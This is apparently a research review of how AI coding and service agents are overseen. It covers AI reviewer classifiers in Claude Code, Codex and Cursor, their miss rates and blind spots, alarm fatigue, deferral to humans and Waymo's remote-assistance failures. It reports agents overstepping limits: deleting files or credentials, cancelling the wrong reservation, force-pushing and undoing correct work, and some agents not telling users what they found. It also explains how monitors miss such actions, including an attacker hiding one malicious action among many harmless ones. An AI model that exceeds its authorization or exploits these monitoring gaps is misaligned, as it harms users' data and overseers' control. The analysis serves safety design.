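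Undoing an agent's action can destroy other people's work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a whole file always erased edits that someone else had made since. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if the two edits were in different paragraphs, but left the decision to a person if they were on the same line. Deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that another user had since added, even though the database then looked the same as it had at the start. Recovery can also depend on the browser. After a tab closed, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a simple web form, but Safari did not.

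Restoring a snapshot does not undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email, a payment or a leaked password. It can even repeat the harm. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents issue different requests after a restoration, which can slip past the checks that normally detect duplicates. An agent that has paid an invoice might therefore send a slightly different request and pay it again.

CAPER avoids this by cutting off the network during the trial run, but the trial then can't show what would happen on a remote server. If the customer database in the earlier example is on another machine, the effects report will list an attempted connection but not the records that would be affected. A fixed gate is therefore hardest to replace for remote deletions, payments and messages. The trial also provides little evidence about a program that detects the sandbox or delays its damage.

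### Whether agents take more care when an act is final

A rule that escalates irreversible actions would matter less if agents became cautious by themselves. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., November 2026) tested this. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search displays one reservation but returns a count of two matches, so the agent should open the second or ask which one the user means. The tool's description includes a warning that a cancellation is permanent.

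The researchers also tested 13 older models in a version where the agent could undo the action. Agents that had held back when the action was permanent now acted more often, so permanence had made some of them more careful. But of the 12 models that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 told the user about that match in at most half of those runs. The undo option is of little use to a user who doesn't know about the other match. When the action was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it had already cancelled one, much like the agents of Liu and colleagues that acted first and abstained afterwards.

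Agents running on 36 earlier models took the permanent action in 54% of runs despite the reported second match. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did, and opened the second record every time. The researchers did not test these three on the reversible version, so it is unknown whether an action being permanent affects how cautious they are.

A gate outside the agent can block destructive actions that the agent would otherwise take. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. The gate withheld destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from the workspace or the user confirmed a second time, which reduced this over-correction by about 72%. A written instruction to look for such evidence reduced it by about 69%, but an agent can ignore an instruction more easily than a gate.

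The newest models' caution depends on seeing a sign that something is wrong. When the search returned only the first reservation and gave no hint of another, they cancelled it in 93–100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up distinguishes one matching record from two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. A confidence threshold or a warning in the prompt can't separate the cases, and neither can a human reviewer who sees only the same reservation, unless they happen to know the booking.

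The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, two of the newest models changed that person's account in about one conversation in five. The researchers also tested earlier models with a search tool that returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. When users knew their street and gave it truthfully, this tool prevented all changes to the wrong account. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks in this setup, compared with 66.0% when no other customer shared the name and postcode.

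## AI reviewers that decide which actions reach a person

The stricter search tool in the last experiment prevented changes to the wrong account without requiring anyone's approval. Several coding products now try something similar by having an AI reviewer approve or block nearly every risky action an agent can take. The user usually gets involved only when the agent can't find another way to proceed.

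### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

In March 2026, Anthropic described the route an action takes through auto mode:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and any narrow commands the user has already permitted.
2. It allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review those changes through version control.
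3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the same model examines the same material again and reasons before it decides.

When an action is blocked, the agent is told to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Claude Code asks the user after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session.

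In the earlier example with three actions, the file edit passes at the second step. The other two reach the classifier, whose rules make an exception for packages the project already lists. The classifier also has more than twenty blocking rules, and deleting the database would match one of them.

Anthropic's test results, some of which appeared earlier, also show how the fast filter performs alone.

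| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overstepping missed (52 real actions) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. It runs only on actions the filter has flagged, so about three in five of the final misses on real overstepping are actions that the filter caught and the reasoning check then released. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The test includes only overstepping that somebody noticed, and unnoticed overstepping may also be harder for a model to catch.

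In a later comparison with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions in another later test. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. These figures cover both attacks that Anthropic had seen and attacks that it had not.

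Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions planted in outside content could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the agents' own resistance explains nearly all of that result. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The 17% concerns an agent that oversteps while trying to help, so none of these results updates it.

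Some details have changed since March. The agent used to receive the classifier's reason for a block, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in most sessions it now receives only a fixed message. Repeated blocks used to end a run that had no user to ask, but now the agent continues without the blocked action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in recent versions now start in auto mode on every plan.

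### The reviewers in Codex and Cursor

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, the AI reviewer for requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review received 720 requests and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Besides the 90.3% of synthetic overstepping mentioned earlier, the reviewer denied 99.3% of cases with three kinds of planted instructions. Recall, the share of such cases denied, fell to 90.2% when the test included every kind of planted instruction, although the team considered most of the additional misses minor. On a harder monitoring test, recall was 96.1%, but that test counted a success if the reviewer rejected any action in a run, and in real use an earlier action could already have done the damage.

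The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily false alarms, since the users may have been wrong to approve them.

Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

In July 2026, some users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when full access was enabled and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was in use (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is consistent with the sandbox and Auto-review preventing such deletions, but nobody can tell how much they help without knowing how many people use each setting.

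Cursor, another coding tool, uses a small model as its reviewer. According to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, the reviewer can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak built a test set of 6,122 labelled actions from internal sessions and added synthetic dangerous cases, but they give no miss rate. The block rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer blocks the right actions, because blocking 4% at random would give the same figure.

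| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What skips the AI reviewer | Reads, most project edits, narrow allowed commands | Actions permitted inside the sandbox | Many allowlisted or sandboxed commands |
| What the reviewer works from | User's messages and the agent's actions, without their results | Conversation, actions and their results | The action and the user's request; it can also read project files |
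| Reported false alarms or blocks | Blocks 0.4% of harmless actions | Denies about 1% of requests | Blocks about 4% of checked actions |
| Reported misses on overstepping | 17%, real cases | 9.7%, synthetic cases | None given |

The miss rates for Claude Code and Codex come from different cases, so they don't show which reviewer is better.

### Mistaking a remark for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, which can overwrite the existing history, and the classifier treats the request as permission. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change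 that helped more than it hurt.

An AI reviewer has to infer consent from what the user said before anyone proposed the action. Manual approval doesn't require this inference, because the user consents by approving the action itself, however carelessly.

Claude Code's classifier makes that inference with little information. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and withholds the results of the agent's actions because they may contain planted instructions. Including both made the classifier worse on the overstepping test. Withholding the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

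Suppose the developer in the database example had told the agent to delete any leftover test databases. The classifier would receive that request and the command to delete a database, but not the earlier output showing that this database holds customer records. Approving the command would be reasonable given what the classifier received, but it would destroy the records.

In tests for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it appeared in the user's message. This is right when users understand what they are asking for, but it gives little protection to those who don't.

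Some current models can judge permissions correctly when they are stated explicitly. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI reviewers the same operation with different evidence of authority. For instance, a refund might be allowed under an active delegation but forbidden once someone had revoked the delegation. Two of the reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, built to detect unsafe content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Everyday requests are harder because users rarely state the limits.

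*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a request to tidy a folder. A cautious agent deletes two junk files and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. The paper calls this a failure of authorization because the agent is capable of the task.

Anthropic has since replaced some of the inference with firmer rules. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user seems to have agreed. It should also block the agent from deleting a database it didn't create unless the user named that database, which would stop the deletion in the example above. These rules will produce some false alarms, but they don't depend on how the model interprets a vague remark.

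### A stress test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests, written for the study, in which consent is hard to infer. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. They varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Each had a definite answer about which items the agent could touch, and the forbidden items closely resembled the permitted ones.

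The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A stronger Claude model judged whether each one stayed within the user's authorization. Its judgments matched a human checker's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
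| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

Among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones, which is no better than blocking at random. These figures slightly understate its performance, because the agent retried some blocked restarts one at a time, which inflated the count of false alarms. Still, a reviewer that doesn't see the results of the agent's searches can't reliably tell whose job the agent is cancelling.

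The other 51 misses, 44% of the total, never reached the classifier. The exemption for project edits suits source code, but some files in this test recorded the state of a live system, so editing them had much the same effect as running a command.

With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when the researchers turned off all permission checks. The difference is about four tasks out of 128, with one run of each. Auto mode helped most with restarting services, where the share completed safely rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

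When a mistake could do more damage, the classifier became stricter without becoming much more accurate. The miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation of high-risk actions instead of refusing them, so the AI reviewer would escalate these actions rather than block them.

As Ji and colleagues stress, their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested deliberately difficult requests in simulated systems, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also tested the classifier as it was in April 2026, and its rules now cover some of these situations, including commands that affect other people's jobs on a shared cluster. I expect a repeat of the test would give a lower miss rate, but one still well above 17%, because the classifier still doesn't receive the results of the agent's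 searches.

### Escalation or replacement?

In OpenAI's snapshot, the AI reviewer settled on its own 717 of the 720 requests that would otherwise have gone to a user, so it mostly replaces human approval. Auto-review sends people a few of the cases it has already refused, rather than the cases it finds doubtful, as selective escalation would.

Because of that difference, a person who sees only blocked actions can release the harmless ones, which is useful, but can't stop anything the AI reviewer wrongly allowed. The earlier formula for misses under escalation, E₁ + (1 − r)E₂, still applies if E₁ counts the harmful actions the AI reviewer allows and E₂ counts those it blocks but passes to a person to decide. But without the person, all the E₂ actions would have stayed blocked. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous actions and the classifier blocks 89%, leaving 110 misses. If 50 of the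 blocked actions reach a user who stops only 13.6% of them, about 43 more go ahead. Codex reduces this risk by having its reviewer check the user's override.

Claude Code's rule for asking the user also depends on repeated blocks, not on doubt. A single harmful action that the classifier allows never triggers it. And auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so fewer ambiguous requests reach the user that way.

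Designers could instead use signs of doubt to decide when to ask a person, as Kiro's designers already do. Cursor's developers run the same case repeatedly, and if the reviewer allows it six times and blocks it four, they tighten the instructions. A product could ask the user about such a case. Claude Code could ask whenever its fast filter flags an action but its reasoning check clears it.

That last option would add many prompts if it covered everything. Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier, ten of them overstep and the March error rates apply. The user would receive about 810 more prompts, roughly one of them for an overstepping action. With a perfect reviewer, this is worthwhile only if a wrong action is worse than the burden of about 780 reviews. With a reviewer who stops 13.6% of wrong actions, the threshold rises to about 5,700. Few mistakes in ordinary coding are that bad,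 but losing a customer database is. Asking only when the disputed action is also irreversible would remove most of these prompts. Users can already do part of this with "ask" rules, which force a prompt for commands they name even in auto mode.

Replacing the fixed gate with an AI reviewer can still be the better choice. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, an AI reviewer that stops 83% of harmful actions prevents $41,500 of damage, before its own small running cost, compared with $27,800 for a fixed gate with the 59.6% reviewer. If the AI reviewer stops only 19%, as auto mode did in the stress test, it prevents $9,500, which is still more than the $4,800 from a gate with the 13.6% reviewer. Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same requests. People might also have struggled with the similar names, though the user who made the request would at least know what they meant by it.

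### Separate roles, shared errors

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate model should handle approval. Training rewards the main agent for finishing tasks, which pressures it to treat approval boundaries as obstacles. The reviewer only decides whether an action should run, and its developers can test and improve that decision separately.

An agent and its reviewer can still make the same mistakes, even in separate roles. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority 100 times and its reviewer normally misses 10% of such actions. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind 20 of them, it might allow all 20 and eight of the other 80, for a miss rate of 28%. Tests on synthetic cases can fail to reveal this because the errors in them didn't come from the agent under review.

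The same model sometimes serves as both agent and classifier. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the mode was available for agents running on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, and the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6. The agent in the stress test also ran on Sonnet 4.6, so shared misreadings may have contributed to the classifier's misses, although the test can't separate their effect from that of missing information. The classifier now normally runs on Sonnet 5, but it still runs on Sonnet 4.6 when the agent does.

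*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states the concern in its title. Evidence that models favour their own family is mixed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four models judged whether customer service agents had succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards a Claude agent's failures, and GPT-6 Sol was lenient towards GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was harsher on GPT-4o. The study had only two agents, so it couldn't separate the effects of family and ability. The four judges' biases partly cancelled out, and when at least three had to accept a result, the researchers could no longer detect a bias towards either agent.

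Adding a different reviewer can also block a lot of legitimate work. On 1,215 requests with formal access rules, one model that Jing and colleagues tested wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Requiring a second model to agree removed the wrong approval but rejected another 171 lawful requests. The second model is worthwhile only if one wrong approval does more harm than 171 needless refusals, which may be true of payments or deletions but not of routine commands.

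An AI reviewer has fewer harmful actions to catch when the agent itself behaves better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though still rarely. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent oversteps half as often and the reviewer's miss rate stays the same, half as many harmful actions get through. But the miss rate may rise, because training that removes obvious mistakes leaves subtle ones, which a reviewer built on a similar model is more likely to share.

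A second model from the same family can still catch these mistakes if it has evidence the agent lacked, such as the effects report Wu and colleagues give their reviewer.

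## Alarm fatigue and the limits of human attention

Alarm fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from receiving many alerts, most of them false. It can affect selective escalation as well as fixed gates, because a designer who doesn't fully trust an AI reviewer can have it pass more cases to a person.

### How false alarms crowd out real problems

Suppose a share q of an agent's actions is harmful. A filter escalates a share s of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones. Among the cases that reach a person, the share that is really harmful is

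$$\frac{q\,s}{q\,s+(1-q)\,f}$$

In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the classifier had an s of 83% and an f of 0.4%, while the fast filter alone had an s of 93.4% and an f of 8.5%. The table shows what a person would receive if a similar product escalated flagged actions instead of blocking them. The base rates in the first column are assumptions.

| Assumed harmful actions in 10,000 | Classifier: cases sent | Share harmful | Fast filter: cases sent | Share harmful |
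|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 2% | 851 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 48 | 17% | 858 | 1% |
| 100 | 123 | 68% | 935 | 10% |

In the middle row, about one in six of the actions the classifier flags is a real problem, compared with one in 92 for the fast filter. False alarms matter this much because harmless actions are so numerous. For half of the classifier's flags to be real problems, it could flag only about eight of every 10,000 harmless actions, a fifth of its measured rate.

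The share of real problems among the cases the classifier escalates also falls when the agent improves. If the agent oversteps a tenth as often and the classifier stays the same, that share drops from 17% to 2%. The reviewer then finds fewer real problems and has less reason to keep looking for them.

### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have had this problem for decades. Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care require action, according to research cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. *A brief questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in nurses and physicians* cites hundreds of deaths in the United States attributed to alarms that staff answered too late or not at all.

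Drug alerts are closer to approval prompts, because they interrupt a doctor who is about to prescribe. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact. Doctors overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, and the rate varied from 55% to 96% across studies.

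An override rate can't show how much of this is fatigue, for the same reason that a 97% approval rate can't. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 medication alerts and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. A doctor who judged all of them correctly would have overridden about 93%. (The researchers picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably more relevant than that.)

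The important figure is the share of overrides that were mistakes, which ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes, and the field has no agreed measure of alert fatigue.

Even a low rate of mistakes can add up. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended something different in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. If the reviewed overrides were typical, pharmacists would have questioned about 1,100 overall. Half of the alerts came from one pair of blood thinners, so refining a single rule could have removed many of them.

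Screening out unimportant alerts seems to help, though not enough. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices that had screened their alerts, doctors accepted 40% of alerts, about twice the average in the later review. The researchers sampled overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode most often, and judged about a third of those overrides inappropriate. The practices differed from those in the review in many ways, so screening may explain only part of the higher acceptance.

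*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review of 69 publications, found strong evidence that software can reduce alarm fatigue. Most of that work removed technically false alarms, such as those from a loose sensor. Approval prompts are rarely false in that sense, because the agent will run the command if a human approves it. Filtering prompts means judging which genuine requests matter, and according to the review, researchers have paid less attention to the equivalent problem in hospitals.

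### Why people miss rare problems

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they handle the same number of cases. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when it appeared in 1%.

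*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It describes a consistent finding that people distinguish targets from other items about as well when targets are rare as when they are common, but demand more evidence before reporting a rare one. Earlier studies found similar patterns among radiologists and airport screeners, so professional training doesn't remove the effect.

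A small calculation shows why demanding more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each request is. Harmless requests average 0 on this scale, harmful ones average 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If a share m of requests is harmful, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject those that score above

$$t = 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-m}{m}$$

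When half of the requests are harmful, this reviewer misses 16% of the harmful ones. The reviewer misses 42% of them when 17% of requests are harmful, and about 90% when 1% are, with no change in ability. The rule treats refusing a harmless request as just as bad as approving a harmful one. If a miss counts 50 times as much, then when 1% of requests are harmful the reviewer should miss only about a quarter of them, while rejecting 9% of harmless requests. Telling reviewers how much harm a miss would do may therefore help, though people in experiments adjust their decisions much less than this formula implies.

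Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Both explanations could be true, but explaining the stakes addresses the demand for evidence, while shorter sessions address mind wandering.

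Differences in feedback complicate the comparison with approval prompts. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI actions rarely get such explicit feedback, but a developer who approves a thousand commands and sees nothing go wrong gets similar information and learns the same thing from it.

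The effect is hard to remove by other means. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

These results mean that the filter that misses more harmful actions can still lead to fewer misses overall. Of ten harmful actions, the fast filter sends 9.3 to the person and the classifier sends 8.3. If the person behind the fast filter misses 30% of those, as people did in the original experiment when 1% of images had a target, they stop about 6.5. The person behind the classifier stops more than that if they miss fewer than 21%, and does about 810 fewer reviews. Judging a command is different from searching an image, so the exact figures may not carry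 over.

### When escalation recreates the problem

Selective escalation sends people fewer cases than a fixed gate does, and a higher share of those cases are real problems. Both changes should help, but the second is easy to overlook. Dropping half of the prompts at random would save reviewers time, but harmful actions would be just as rare among the remaining prompts.

Chow's rule can undo the improvement by itself. Near the earlier threshold of 0.98, 49 out of 50 cases are false alarms, and nearly all are when an error costs 100,000, as with the customer records. The more damage a miss would do, the rarer real problems are among the cases the rule sends to people.

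Adding agents can also cancel out the classifier's reduction in cases. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and ten are harmful, the classifier sends about 48 cases to a person. Someone covering 20 such agents would receive about 965 cases a day, more than the fast filter would send from a single agent.

### What one escalation takes from the others

The earlier formulas included a fixed cost c for each review. If reviewers get worse as their load grows, each escalation also worsens their review of other cases, which c does not include.

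Let r(n) be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops when handling n cases, and let eᵢ be the expected loss if case i goes ahead without review. Reviewing n cases is worth r(n) times the sum of those losses, minus nc. Adding one more case, with expected loss e, raises the total value only if

$$r(n+1)\,e \;>\; c+\big[r(n)-r(n+1)\big]\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The last term is the protection that the other cases lose. Suppose a reviewer has 50 cases with an expected loss of 10 each, and one more case would lower the share of failures they stop from 60% to 59.5%. The extra case adds 2.5 to the expected loss on the other 50, on top of 1 for the review itself. It is worth escalating only if its own expected loss is above 5.9, compared with 1.7 if the effect on the other cases is ignored. For an action whose failure would mean a loss of 50, the confidence below which the system should escalate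 falls from about 97% to 88%.

A harmless approval request does the most damage in a queue full of serious ones, because a tired reviewer is then more likely to miss something serious. If fatigue affects only later cases, the sum of lost protection should include only those the reviewer hasn't seen yet.

A quota is the simplest way to respect this limit. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert outperformed all the others, ordinary learning to defer would send that person every case. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each person is to be right on each case, then searches for the assignment with the lowest expected cost that keeps everyone within their limit. It needs only one person's decision on each past case, so an organisation can train it on ordinary records.

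In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. But it assumes that a person's accuracy stays the same up to their workload limit, so someone has to set that limit separately.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models the time cases spend waiting for human review. It assumes that experts are always right, but that each case in the queue adds a cost for every round it waits. The threshold for deferring a case changes with the backlog. The system defers only if the expected loss from the model's answer exceeds the review cost plus the expected rise in future costs from a longer queue.

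For example, suppose each waiting case costs 0.1 per round, and the expert has an even chance of finishing a case in each round. If no more cases arrive later, adding a case to a queue of b cases adds 0.2(b + 1) in waiting costs. With an error cost of 50 and a review cost of 1, the confidence threshold is 97.6% when the queue is empty, 90% when 19 cases are waiting and 78% when 49 are.

This is efficient for answering questions but dangerous for an agent's irreversible actions, because the system acts alone more often when people are busiest. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system has to use the AI's answer when the queue is full. An agent can instead hold the action until someone is free, and delaying a database deletion by a day is usually harmless.

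*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as they handle more cases. The system, FALCON, tracks how many cases the person has handled and learns when to send them a case, while keeping the total they handle within a set range.

On one set of photographs, the model alone was right 65% of the time. The simulated people's accuracy started at 70–90%, peaked at 80–100% and eventually fell with fatigue to 40–50%, below the model's. At every level of coverage tested, FALCON beat methods that assume constant human accuracy. The researchers built fatigue into the test, so some advantage was to be expected. A real team's gain would depend on how its members tire.

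### Turan's simulation

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to coding agents. A program combining fixed rules with a language model scored 125 proposed actions for risk, and Turan varied the score above which an action went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for the first C cases. After that, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points with each case, to a minimum of 20%:

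$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell-C)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the number of cases so far. With C = 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum at the 65th case. If the system escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer has only a 20% chance of stopping any dangerous action among the last 60.

| Cases before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
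|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let more danger through in all three settings. But this result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to human data. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human study. The closest human evidence is the apparent decline over a session among Anthropic's testers.

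The 64–72% range is an even less reliable guide. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, a far higher share than an agent produces in ordinary work, so a system has to escalate often. If only one action in a thousand were dangerous, the safest escalation rate under the same curve would probably be much lower, provided the filter could find that action.

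The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of approval. With a policy that escalated 26%, the attack had no chance of approval until there were about 100 harmless actions. These figures cover only attacks that reach the reviewer, but a policy that escalates less makes it easier for a malicious action to avoid review.

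### When every system asks at once

Staffing for escalation usually relies on cases arriving independently. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of requesting help in any minute. They will send an average of eight requests a minute, and the number will exceed 18 less than once in a thousand minutes. A team that can handle 20 requests a minute will almost never fall behind, unless something makes all the cars request help at the same time.

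On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some delayed responses added to congestion. By the definitions used earlier, the cars were asking for advice, since a car can reject the answer, but they still waited for a reply.

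Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and workers retrieved it in the rest. Some news and city accounts refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops, not all of which were at dark signals.

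The waiting also caused harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) says that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, in one case delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. The main problem on this occasion was getting an answer at all, although remote workers can also give wrong answers, as when one led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus.

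As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo has not said how many were working on the evening of the power cut. It is also unclear how often the cars request help in normal conditions. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to say how often remote workers step in.

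Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and called the event an "operational management failure". But the escalation rule was also part of the problem. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. A request that causes almost no delay when a few cars share a team can cause much more when hundreds do, because each request holds up the others.

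More staff would have shortened the queue, but most of them would have been answering the same question. Waymo's main fix was to let staff mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars need to request help less often at dark signals. It also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. Software teams could do the same when, for example, an expired password makes 300 coding agents stop and request a new one. One person can answer once for all of them and take more time than 300 separate prompts would allow. The answer needs that extra care because a mistake would affect every agent.

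## What is lost when people see only escalated cases

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

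There was no crash, and the NTSB has not determined the cause. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered, so distance from the scene may not explain the error. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey blames the wrong answer and asks whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated information, but the NTSB has confirmed neither point. The car's software may also have contributed. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the federal road safety regulator is reviewing whether a software fix for this problem worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. It is unclear how many involved a remote worker.

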